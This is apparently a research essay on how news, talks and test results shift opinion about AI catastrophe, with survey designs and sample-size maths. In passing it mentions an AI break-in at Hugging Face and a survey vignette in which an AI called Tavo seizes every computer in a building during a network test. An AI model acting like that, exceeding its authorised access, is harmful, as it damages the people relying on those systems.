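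Hoes and Gilardi tested the criticism that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms and found no consistent evidence for it. In the second experiment, headlines about existential risk lowered ratings of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, but the effect disappeared in the third. In the first experiment, the same headlines made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. Frightening news about one danger may therefore raise concern about others, which could help explain why so many worries rose together in YouGov's polls in spring 2025.

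A longer text can also change how likely people say a catastrophe is. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes an experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI, a hopeful one, one that moved from fear to hope, or no article. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of those who read no article. The groups differed in the same way when asked how likely such a catastrophe was within five and ten years.

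The frightening article was also less credible to readers than the hopeful one, which weakened its effect. Because the study used only one article for each tone, some other feature of the text could explain part of the difference too. Johanna urges caution because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

Describing a danger in more detail may add little to people's concern once they know what it is. Travis M., in *Study Report*, describes an October 2025 study for the website Clearer Thinking in which 403 Americans rated 16 worries about AI, from deepfakes to superintelligence. They also rated their general concern before and after reading about all 16, but the report doesn't give the size of that change. It relies instead on a randomized comparison in which about half the participants read a one-sentence definition of each worry and the others also read a longer description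 with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher in the second group on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Travis M. concludes that more detailed descriptions don't meaningfully increase concern, but the sample is too small to support that. The median score was 2.63 and three-quarters of participants scored above 2, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.9. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would then run from slightly below zero to about 0.3, so the study could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Hoes and Gilardi found. Both groups also read the definitions, so the comparison can't show what happens when someone first learns of a danger.

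The evidence on experts is even thinner. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, most of them academics. They rated nine statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts, which included an essay by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid near-future scenario and a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Opinion moved slightly towards concern, but not significantly, and the scenario had much the same effect as the magazine article.

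Field suggests that experts hold firm worldviews that they find hard to revise. The experts might instead have heard the arguments before, though 63% knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as survival. But the small sample is enough to explain why the survey found no clear effect from the readings. Only 87 people reached the final part, about 22 per reading. Given how much their answers varied, comparing two readings afterwards would reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more on the five-point scale, roughly four times the effect of the headlines on the public.

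### The same people before and after

Comparing people's answers before and after a talk or article assumes that the answers would otherwise have stayed the same. This is plausible over a single evening, when little other news can arrive. The assumption fails if people work out which answer the researcher hopes for, or if those who stay for the second survey differ from those who leave.

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Attendees chose one of seven probability ranges for AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares reported the answers in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public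 Event*, so Soares was helping to measure the effect of his own talk.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone who answered twice | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

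The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The 20-point gap between these bands overstates the shift, because the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9% and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters who saw the same statement in a July 2023 poll. Self-selection doesn't explain the change during the evening, because each person's later answers are compared with their own earlier ones. But people who choose to attend such a talk may be easier to persuade than those who don't.

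Newcomers changed their estimates most, perhaps because the arguments were new to them or because they deferred more readily to a confident speaker. A subtler problem with the table is that people reported their familiarity only after the event, so someone shaken by the talk might have decided, looking back, that they had known very little.

Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If many of them left unconvinced, the average change across the whole audience was smaller than the surveys showed. Anonymous polling reduces the pressure to agree with a speaker but can't remove it. Polling a second audience that heard a different talk would have helped separate the effect of that pressure from the effect of the arguments.

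The Existential Risk Observatory used a similar method to test real media coverage. In *AI x-risk in the news*, an item from The Economist raised the median level of concern by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That is a far larger increase than the headlines produced in the randomized experiments, even allowing for the longer scale. Part of the gap could arise because people who rate their concern before and after reading about extinction can guess what the researcher expects. The Observatory suggests that trusted sources are more persuasive, but The Economist's item also differed in content from the others. Showing readers the same article under several publications' names would be a better test of the source's effect.

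Asking people how much their views have changed provides even weaker evidence. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of readers said a three-minute article on superintelligence had made them moderately or much more concerned, but some of them may have been just as concerned before reading it.

### When news breaks during a survey

When a major event happens during a poll, researchers can compare people who answered before the news with those who answered after it. This shows how the public reacts in ordinary life, where no researcher chooses what they read. The comparison works only if the two groups are otherwise alike, the news did not leak early, and no other relevant event happened at the same time.

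An analyst can partly check whether the news caused the difference between people surveyed before it and people surveyed after it. The two groups should match in traits that the news can't change, such as age and education. They also shouldn't differ on a question unrelated to the news, such as concern about nuclear war. Splitting the sample at a date when nothing happened should show no difference.

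Rutgers' survey of July 2026, which was under way when OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, could detect a difference of about five points. But many respondents would not have heard the news, and this dilutes the result:

difference between the groups = share who heard × average change among them

If a quarter of the later group had heard of the break-in, those people's answers would have had to change by 20 points to produce a five-point difference between the groups. The share who had heard may have been even smaller. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that most participants in its August focus groups had not heard of the break-in. So even if Rutgers' data showed no difference, the few who knew might have reacted strongly.

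If a fifth of the public saw headlines like those in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and moved up by 0.25 points, the national average would rise by 0.05. That is only about one standard error when comparing two polls of 1,200 people.

### Incidents, warnings and everyday worries

Engagious also came closest to comparing a warning with an incident. In its focus groups, conservative and liberal men and women reacted to a script about AI risk. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. It reports a "sizable persuasive effect", and many participants were horrified.

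This suggests that a real incident can persuade people who dismiss the executives' warnings. But the comparison can't isolate the incident's effect, because Engagious did not randomly assign people to the scripts and it also changed other parts of the text. The new version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have disarmed sceptics. It also dropped a claim that AI is making people dumber. Engagious gives no sample size or measured effect.

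The three executives are also a poor test of whether people follow *trusted* messengers, because few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies. A scientist or a general might have persuaded more conservatives. Zhang's *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) tested the effect of the messenger by assigning 635 Chinese adults to one of six information sources, including scientists, governments, AI companies and AI itself. It measured their fear of AI and how credible they found the information. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences between sources.

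Messages about everyday harms seem to make people want to act more than messages about extinction do. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. To find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, they showed each person 15 sets of four messages and asked them to choose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

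Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Their test supports this for petitions and phone calls, but it is weak evidence about belief. Participants did not rate their concern before and after the messages, and those who found all four convincing still had to choose one as the least compelling. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Johanna show that warnings about extinction can raise people's sense of the risk, though a message can do this without making the risk a priority for them.

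Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor result to people's reluctance to think about death, their weak grasp of exponential growth and their lack of any experience comparable to an AI takeover. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. The test also took place nine months before the Hugging Face break-in became public. Engagious' results suggest that an extinction message built around a real event might now do better.

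### News coverage and concern

Search data partly support the idea that attention follows news coverage. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when scientists and executives published their statement on the subject. An international summit on AI safety that November had little effect on searches. In August 2025, news about the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot set off a much larger wave of searches about AI and suicide. Searches for "AI extinction" rose at the same time, although the story contained no new evidence about extinction.

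That last rise is what the attention explanation predicts, because coverage of one harm seems to have brought another to mind. But people may search out of curiosity rather than worry, and searches for "AI extinction" started from a very low level.

Sanguinetti and Palomo built an "AI anxiety index" from newspaper headlines, as summarized in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024). They found that headlines about AI became more frequent and more negative after ChatGPT's launch, especially in regional papers. This fits the rise in public concern in 2023, but the index doesn't measure readers' views, and editors may print alarming headlines because their readers are already alarmed.

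Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are better evidence that headlines affect readers, because participants were randomly assigned to the headlines they saw. But comparing readers of headlines about existential risk with a control group that saw nothing can't separate the effect of an alarming tone from the effect of any reminder of AI. The people who saw five cheerful headlines are a better comparison group, because they were thinking about AI too.

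Bad press can also make people dislike AI without making them think a disaster is more likely. Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 Germans about 71 possible effects of AI. Perceived risks and benefits explained 96% of the variation in how positively people rated these effects, while expected likelihood had no significant relation to the ratings. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) later compared the public with 119 academic experts and found that the experts gave risks less weight relative to benefits. The same story could therefore turn the public against AI and leave experts' attitudes unchanged, even if both groups drew the same conclusion about the danger.

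### What each explanation predicts

The explanations based on evidence, attention, trusted messengers and measurement make different predictions, though a single poll rarely separates them.

| Explanation | Timing of the shift | Persistence | Who moves | Response to unpublicized results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | When people learn of an informative result | Lasts until new evidence points the other way | People who did not expect the result | Anyone who sees the result revises their estimate |
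| Attention | When coverage rises, whatever the story | Fades when coverage stops | People who follow the news | None, though any reminder of AI risk raises concern briefly |
| Trusted messengers | When a prominent figure speaks, even without a new result | Lasts while the figure keeps the same position and people's trust | People who trust the speaker | None until someone they trust endorses the result |
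| Measurement | When the wording, format or sample changes | Lasts as long as the new version does | Whoever answers the new version | None |

Hoes and Gilardi asked randomly chosen groups the same questions in the same experiment, and the groups still answered differently, so measurement can't explain every shift. Participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted, but that is less of a problem when each person sees only one set of headlines and answers once.

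The predictions about whose views change have some support. At Harvard, newcomers changed their estimates more than people who already knew the arguments, as the evidence explanation predicts. In Engagious' first round, the executives' warnings worked better on liberals than on conservatives, which fits the messenger explanation if liberals trusted those executives more. Both results come from small or informal studies without a control group.

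These studies measured people's answers soon after they read or heard something, and none reports asking them again weeks later to see whether the change had lasted.

None of these experiments showed people a little-known evaluation result, such as the tests that led Anthropic to add biological-risk safeguards in May 2025, or compared the effect of such a result with that of an embarrassing failure. They show that information about catastrophe changes people's answers, but leave open whether evidence of danger changes them more than a failure that is merely embarrassing.

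A single experiment could test whether evidence, attention or the messenger matters most. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about Anthropic's biological-risk tests, Grok's antisemitic posts, a famous scientist's warning with no new result behind it, or an unrelated AI story. They would ask for a risk estimate immediately and again a month later. If evidence matters most, the group that read about the biological-risk tests should give the highest estimates and still hold them a month later. If attention matters most, all three alarming stories should raise estimates at first, but the rise should fade. If the messenger matters most, the scientist's warning should have the largest effect, mainly on people who trust the scientist.

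A study would need about 1,550 people per group, or 6,200 across four groups, to detect a five-percentage-point difference between two groups in the share who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. If a third of participants did not return a month later, researchers would need to start with about 9,300. That sample is large but realistic, since Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) recruited 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for an experiment on beliefs about AI's economic effects.

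## Building indicators that separate embarrassment from danger

Experiments show how people react to stories that researchers choose. To learn how real events change opinion, pollsters need to have questions ready before the news arrives, because they can't record afterwards what people had expected. Five indicators would help distinguish reactions to danger from reactions to embarrassment, and a repeated survey of the same people could include them all.

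Every indicator except the paired descriptions relies on a risk question that stays exactly the same in every wave, such as:

> What is the percentage chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by the end of 2100?

### Paired descriptions

The simplest indicator compares people's reactions to a laughable, harmless failure and a polished, dangerous ability. Respondents might read these descriptions:

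> Someone preparing a trivia night asks an AI system called Tavo which African countries start with K. Tavo answers that there are none.

> A company lets an AI system called Tavo test its network. Within an hour, Tavo finds a flaw nobody knew about and takes control of every computer in the building.

After each description, they rate from 0 to 10 how concerned it makes them about an AI catastrophe. The score is the network rating minus the trivia rating. A score near zero means any story about AI worries people equally.

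The trivia question comes from the survey by Li and colleagues, who took two precautions worth copying. They used a fictional chatbot so that opinions about a real product wouldn't affect the answers. They also had eight specialists check their 24 scenarios, and moved two scenarios to a different category as a result.

Respondents who see both descriptions can easily guess what the researcher is looking for. A pollster should therefore randomize the order and base the main comparison on the description each person read first.

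The two descriptions differ in competence as well as danger, so a high score could simply mean that people find competent machines frightening. Adding a polished but harmless feat, such as a perfect wedding speech, and a clumsy but dangerous one would separate the two effects. Suppose the average ratings are 2 for the trivia mistake, 4 for the speech, 5 for the clumsy break-in and 7 for the polished one. Danger then adds three points and polish adds two. With only the original pair, a researcher would have attributed the whole five-point gap to danger.

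### Conditional forecasts

People can also say in advance how a test result would change their minds:

> What is the chance that this test finds a dangerous ability? If it does, what will your answer to the risk question be? What will it be if it doesn't?

The score is the actual change in a respondent's estimate divided by the change they committed to. If someone said a bad result would raise their estimate from 5% to 10%, and they then answer 8%, they score 0.6. A score of 1 means they changed their estimate as much as they said they would, and a higher score means they changed it more. The ratio is useless for people who committed to almost no change, so an analyst should look at their actual change instead.

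Without such a record, claims about who changed their mind are hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the assessment had moved many people towards shorter timelines. That may be true, but it is unclear how many people moved, how far, or whether they had already expected the result.

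A laboratory trial from the summer of 2025 is much better documented. The nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 beginners to attempt biology tasks related to making a virus, using either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), said the outcome surprised many experts. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the outcome. Their median forecast was that 27% of beginners with AI and 12% of those without it would finish the three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%.

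Stated intentions may still be a poor guide to behavior. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

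Some months later, Parry and colleagues asked their own panel almost the same question, and the median was again 0.3%. If forecasters generally had updated as the earlier group said it would, the median should have been closer to 1.5%. The panels contained different people, and many in the later one may not have heard about o3's result. The earlier experts may also have exaggerated how much the result would change their estimates, and only asking the same people again could show whether they did.

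The condition must also be precise. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts at METR's tasks would raise models' time horizons by 28–47%. A question about time horizons should therefore specify METR's published figure and its current method, so that a change in method doesn't determine the answer.

The threshold should also be far from the existing trend. Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026. If that doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach about 100 hours by late June 2027, so a result of 100 hours then would confirm what a well-informed respondent already expected. A horizon of 300 hours, or one still at 30, would be much more informative.

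### Knowledge checks

A result can't change the mind of someone who has never heard of it, and someone who misunderstood it may react to something that didn't happen. A pollster can check both:

> Before today, had you heard that METR estimated an AI system's time horizon at 27 hours? Which of these is closest to what that means?

The answer options could be that the AI worked alone for 27 hours, that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, that it can replace an employee for 27 hours a week, or "not sure". Respondents score 0 if they haven't heard of the result, 1 if they have but choose a wrong answer, and 2 if they have and choose the right one. People often misinterpreted METR's original chart, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarized by Newsroom America, so mistakes are likely.

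Some respondents claim to have heard of every event on a list, so the list should include an invented one. Suppose 30% say they heard of the real event and 8% say they heard of the invented one. If 8% of the people who hadn't heard of the real event also claim they had, the share who had actually heard of it is (30 − 8)/(100 − 8), or about 24%.

People who follow AI news may have been more worried before the event, so an analyst should compare how much worry changed among informed and uninformed people, not how worried they are. The knowledge questions should come after the risk question, since respondents learn about the event from them.

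Even someone who understands a result may be unable to judge it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the company's research speed, so careful readers still had to take METR's conclusion largely on trust. If their risk estimates rise, the cause could be that trust as much as the evidence.

### Placebo events

In medicine, a placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient. The equivalent here is an event that gets heavy coverage but has a likelihood ratio close to 1, such as Google's AI search summaries recommending glue on pizza. The pollster puts the risk question to people shortly before and after the placebo, exactly as for a serious event, and can also show some respondents a short summary first:

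> Google's AI search summaries told people to use glue to keep cheese on their pizza. After reading this, what is your answer to the risk question?

The score is the change after the serious event minus the change after a placebo with similar coverage. If the share of people giving at least a 10% chance of catastrophe rises by four points after a dangerous test result and by three after the glue story, only one point can be attributed to the evidence.

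Good placebos are hard to find, since only one of the 11 graded events, Google's blunders, scored 0 for bearing on catastrophic risk. A placebo can also lower risk estimates. If the glue story makes AI look too stupid to be dangerous and lowers estimates by two points, subtracting that change would turn a four-point rise into a six-point one. It is safer to use several placebos, chosen before anyone sees the polls, and to report each change separately as well as the difference.

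### Follow-ups at one, three and six months

To find out whether a change lasts, the pollster repeats the risk question one, three and six months after the event and adds:

> Since we last spoke, have you heard any news that made you more or less worried about AI? What was it?

The score is the share of the original change that remains. If the percentage of respondents who give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe rises from 40% before an event to 46% just after it, then falls to 42% six months later, a third of the change remains. When the initial change is only two or three points, sampling noise can make the score almost any number.

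A shift can also fade for good reasons. The biology trial's results came out in February 2026, and an informed reader could reasonably have lowered their risk estimate in response. The same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it on biology questions answered at a computer. In November, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the 2025 models had given beginners bad advice that 2026 models no longer give. After reading both papers, the same reader could reasonably have raised their estimate again. Without the question about other news, this reversal would look like a brief reaction to a headline.

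### A worked design for a biological-risk trial

Suppose researchers repeat the biology trial with newer models. A month before the results, a pollster replaces the general risk question with a closer one and asks:

1. What is the chance that, by the end of 2035, someone uses AI to cause a disease outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people?
2. What is the chance that at least three times as many beginners finish the tasks with AI as without it, by a margin too large to be luck?
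3. If that happens, what will your answer to question 1 be?
4. If it doesn't happen, what will your answer to question 1 be?

The answers commit different people to very different reactions.

| Respondent | Outbreak risk now | Chance of a large AI advantage | Risk if it appears | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would be surprised | 4% | 25% | 10% | 2% |
| Already expects it | 8% | 90% | 8.5% | 3.5% |
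| Thinks the trial is irrelevant | 1% | 25% | 1% | 1% |

All three are consistent, because each current estimate equals the weighted average of the two later ones. For the respondent who would be surprised, 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. Going from 4% to 10% implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.7.

The pollster repeats question 1 in the week after the results and at one, three and six months, and ends each interview with a knowledge check. A fair check would offer "AI made no clear difference to finishing all the tasks" and "AI was no help at all" as separate answers. After the 2025 trial, only the first was correct, because Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 steps.

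With everyone's commitments on record, an analyst can fit a line across the panel:

actual change = a + b × committed change

Here b measures how closely people followed their own commitments, and a is the change common to everyone, regardless of what they had said. The table shows what to expect if the trial finds a large AI advantage.

| | Evidence | Attention | Habituation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted line | b near 1, a near 0 | b near 0, a above 0 | b and a both near 0 |
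| Who changes | People who understood the result and hadn't expected it | Anyone who saw the coverage | Few people, even among those who understood it and had expected to react |
| After a placebo | Little change | A similar rise | Little change |
| At six months | The change lasts unless new evidence arrives | The change has mostly gone | There was little to lose |
| After the next result of similar strength | People again do what they said | Depends on the coverage | b is lower than last time |

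The advance questions help distinguish people who have got used to alarming news (habituation) from people who stay calm because they expected the result. The respondent who already expected a large advantage predicted a rise of half a point, so staying near 8% is consistent with that prediction. Someone who predicted going from 4% to 10%, understood the result and stayed at 4% has either become habituated or never meant the original answer. A series of results would help to tell which, because habituation should make b fall over time, while careless answers should keep it low from the start.

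A reassuring result would be an even better test of whether evidence or attention drives opinion. If evidence does, people who thought the trial mattered should become less worried. If attention does, the coverage should remind people of a danger and make them more worried. The 2025 trial was a good opportunity to test this, but only the forecasters' reactions are known.

Three months after their first survey, Parry and colleagues told 65 of the forecasters the trial's result and asked them again about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small fall may not be a response to the reassuring result. The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately should have been the least surprised, but six of them (40%) also lowered their estimates, the same share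 as in the whole group.

With only 15 people, this could easily be chance. Participants also saw each other's forecasts, so some may have moved towards the group instead of responding to the trial. A new study should show people the result and record their answers before showing them what others think.

The result was less reassuring than it looked because the trial was small and far fewer people succeeded than expected. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the researchers had planned the trial expecting 18.8% of beginners to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Only about five people succeeded without AI and four with it. If AI had doubled a 6.6% success rate, a trial this small would have found a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. Respondents need to know the size of a trial before they say how much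 its result would change their estimates of risk.

The forecasters also said in advance how the results of a repeat trial would change their estimates. If 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. That result would surprise them, because they expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in 2026.

### How many people the survey needs

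To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size d, a survey needs about this many people:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. V measures how much answers vary. For two fresh samples, with shares p₁ before and p₂ after:

V = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)

For a rise from 40% to 43%, V is 0.485, so each wave needs about 4,200 people. In a matched panel, each person's two answers tend to agree, which reduces V by:

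2r√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

If the correlation r is 0.7, V falls to 0.146 and about 1,270 people are enough. In such a panel, about 9% of people would become concerned between the waves and 6% would stop being concerned, for a net rise of three points.

Typical polls interview 1,000 to 1,600 people. The table shows the smallest shift from 40% that they have an 80% chance of detecting.

| People per wave | Fresh samples | Matched panel (r = 0.7) |
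|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.2 points | 3.4 points |
| 1,600 | 4.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 4,200 | 3.0 points | 1.6 points |

Comparing two ordinary polls of 1,000 people each would miss a real three-point shift nearly three times out of four. Many of the unchanged figures in the public record are therefore weak evidence that opinion stayed the same.

A correlation of 0.7 may be optimistic. In Annenberg's panel, answers about AI's effect on the country correlated at 0.64, which would raise the required sample from 1,270 to about 1,520 people. If answers about catastrophe correlate at only 0.5, it would be about 2,100. Even at 0.7, weighting with Annenberg's design effect of 1.68 would raise the requirement from 1,270 to about 2,130, and if a third of the panel drops out within six months, the pollster would have to start with about 3,200.

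Comparing groups within the panel requires even more people. If half of the respondents had heard about the trial, showing that their concern rose three points more than everyone else's would take about 5,100 people, or about 6,800 if only a quarter had heard. Randomly assigning people to read about the trial, a placebo or nothing would take about 2,540 per group, or about 7,600 in total. These figures don't account for weighting or dropouts.

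A panel is still much cheaper than fresh samples over five waves. Without dropouts or weighting, it takes about 6,350 interviews, compared with 21,000.

### What can go wrong

Taking part in a panel makes people less typical of the public. Someone who has just predicted the result of a biology trial will probably notice it in the news, and may look it up. The pollster can measure this effect by interviewing a fresh sample once, after the event. If 40% of the panel and 25% of the fresh sample have heard of the result, the panel probably exaggerates the public's reaction by a factor of about 1.6, assuming that people who hear the news react alike in both groups.

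Conditional answers may also be careless. A respondent might put the risk at 5% now, 10% after a bad result and 6% after a good one. These answers are inconsistent, because the current estimate should fall between the other two. An online survey can flag the problem and let people correct their answers. It should also keep the originals, so that an analyst can see whether the corrections change the conclusion.

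Careless answers flatten the fitted line. If half of the variation in people's commitments is random noise, b will be about 0.5 even when everyone follows their true intentions exactly, and an analyst could mistake this for habituation. The analyst could estimate the noise by asking some people the same conditional questions again a week later, before the results come out.

Badly framed questions are harder to repair, and experienced researchers write them too. LEAP's first report presented 23% as the average expert's probability of rapid progress, but the figure was a predicted share of the panel's votes.

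*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) compares this to treating a candidate's predicted share of the vote as the chance of winning.

The difference can be large. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress is only 10% likely. They expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 10% to do so if it isn't. Their best prediction of the share choosing "rapid" is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% = 18%, nearly double their own estimate of the probability.

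One LEAP report author replied that the question was worded that way because researchers can reward people for accurately predicting the panel's verdict, whereas nobody can objectively settle which scenario came true. That is a good reason to ask the question, but not to report the answer as a probability. By December 2, 2025, less than three weeks after the criticism began, the institute had corrected the report and its online announcement.

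The critic also objected that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress, including AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. People who expected less had no option that matched their view, and the choices may have made rapid progress seem more normal. The report's author replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Both points can be fair if respondents disagree about what AI can do now, so a survey should ask about current abilities separately before asking about the future.

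For the biology trial, the pollster should ask for each person's own probability and, separately, for a prediction that the trial's results will prove right or wrong. It would also help to have about 20 people explain their answers aloud before the survey starts. Doing this for LEAP would probably have revealed that some people were answering the wrong question.
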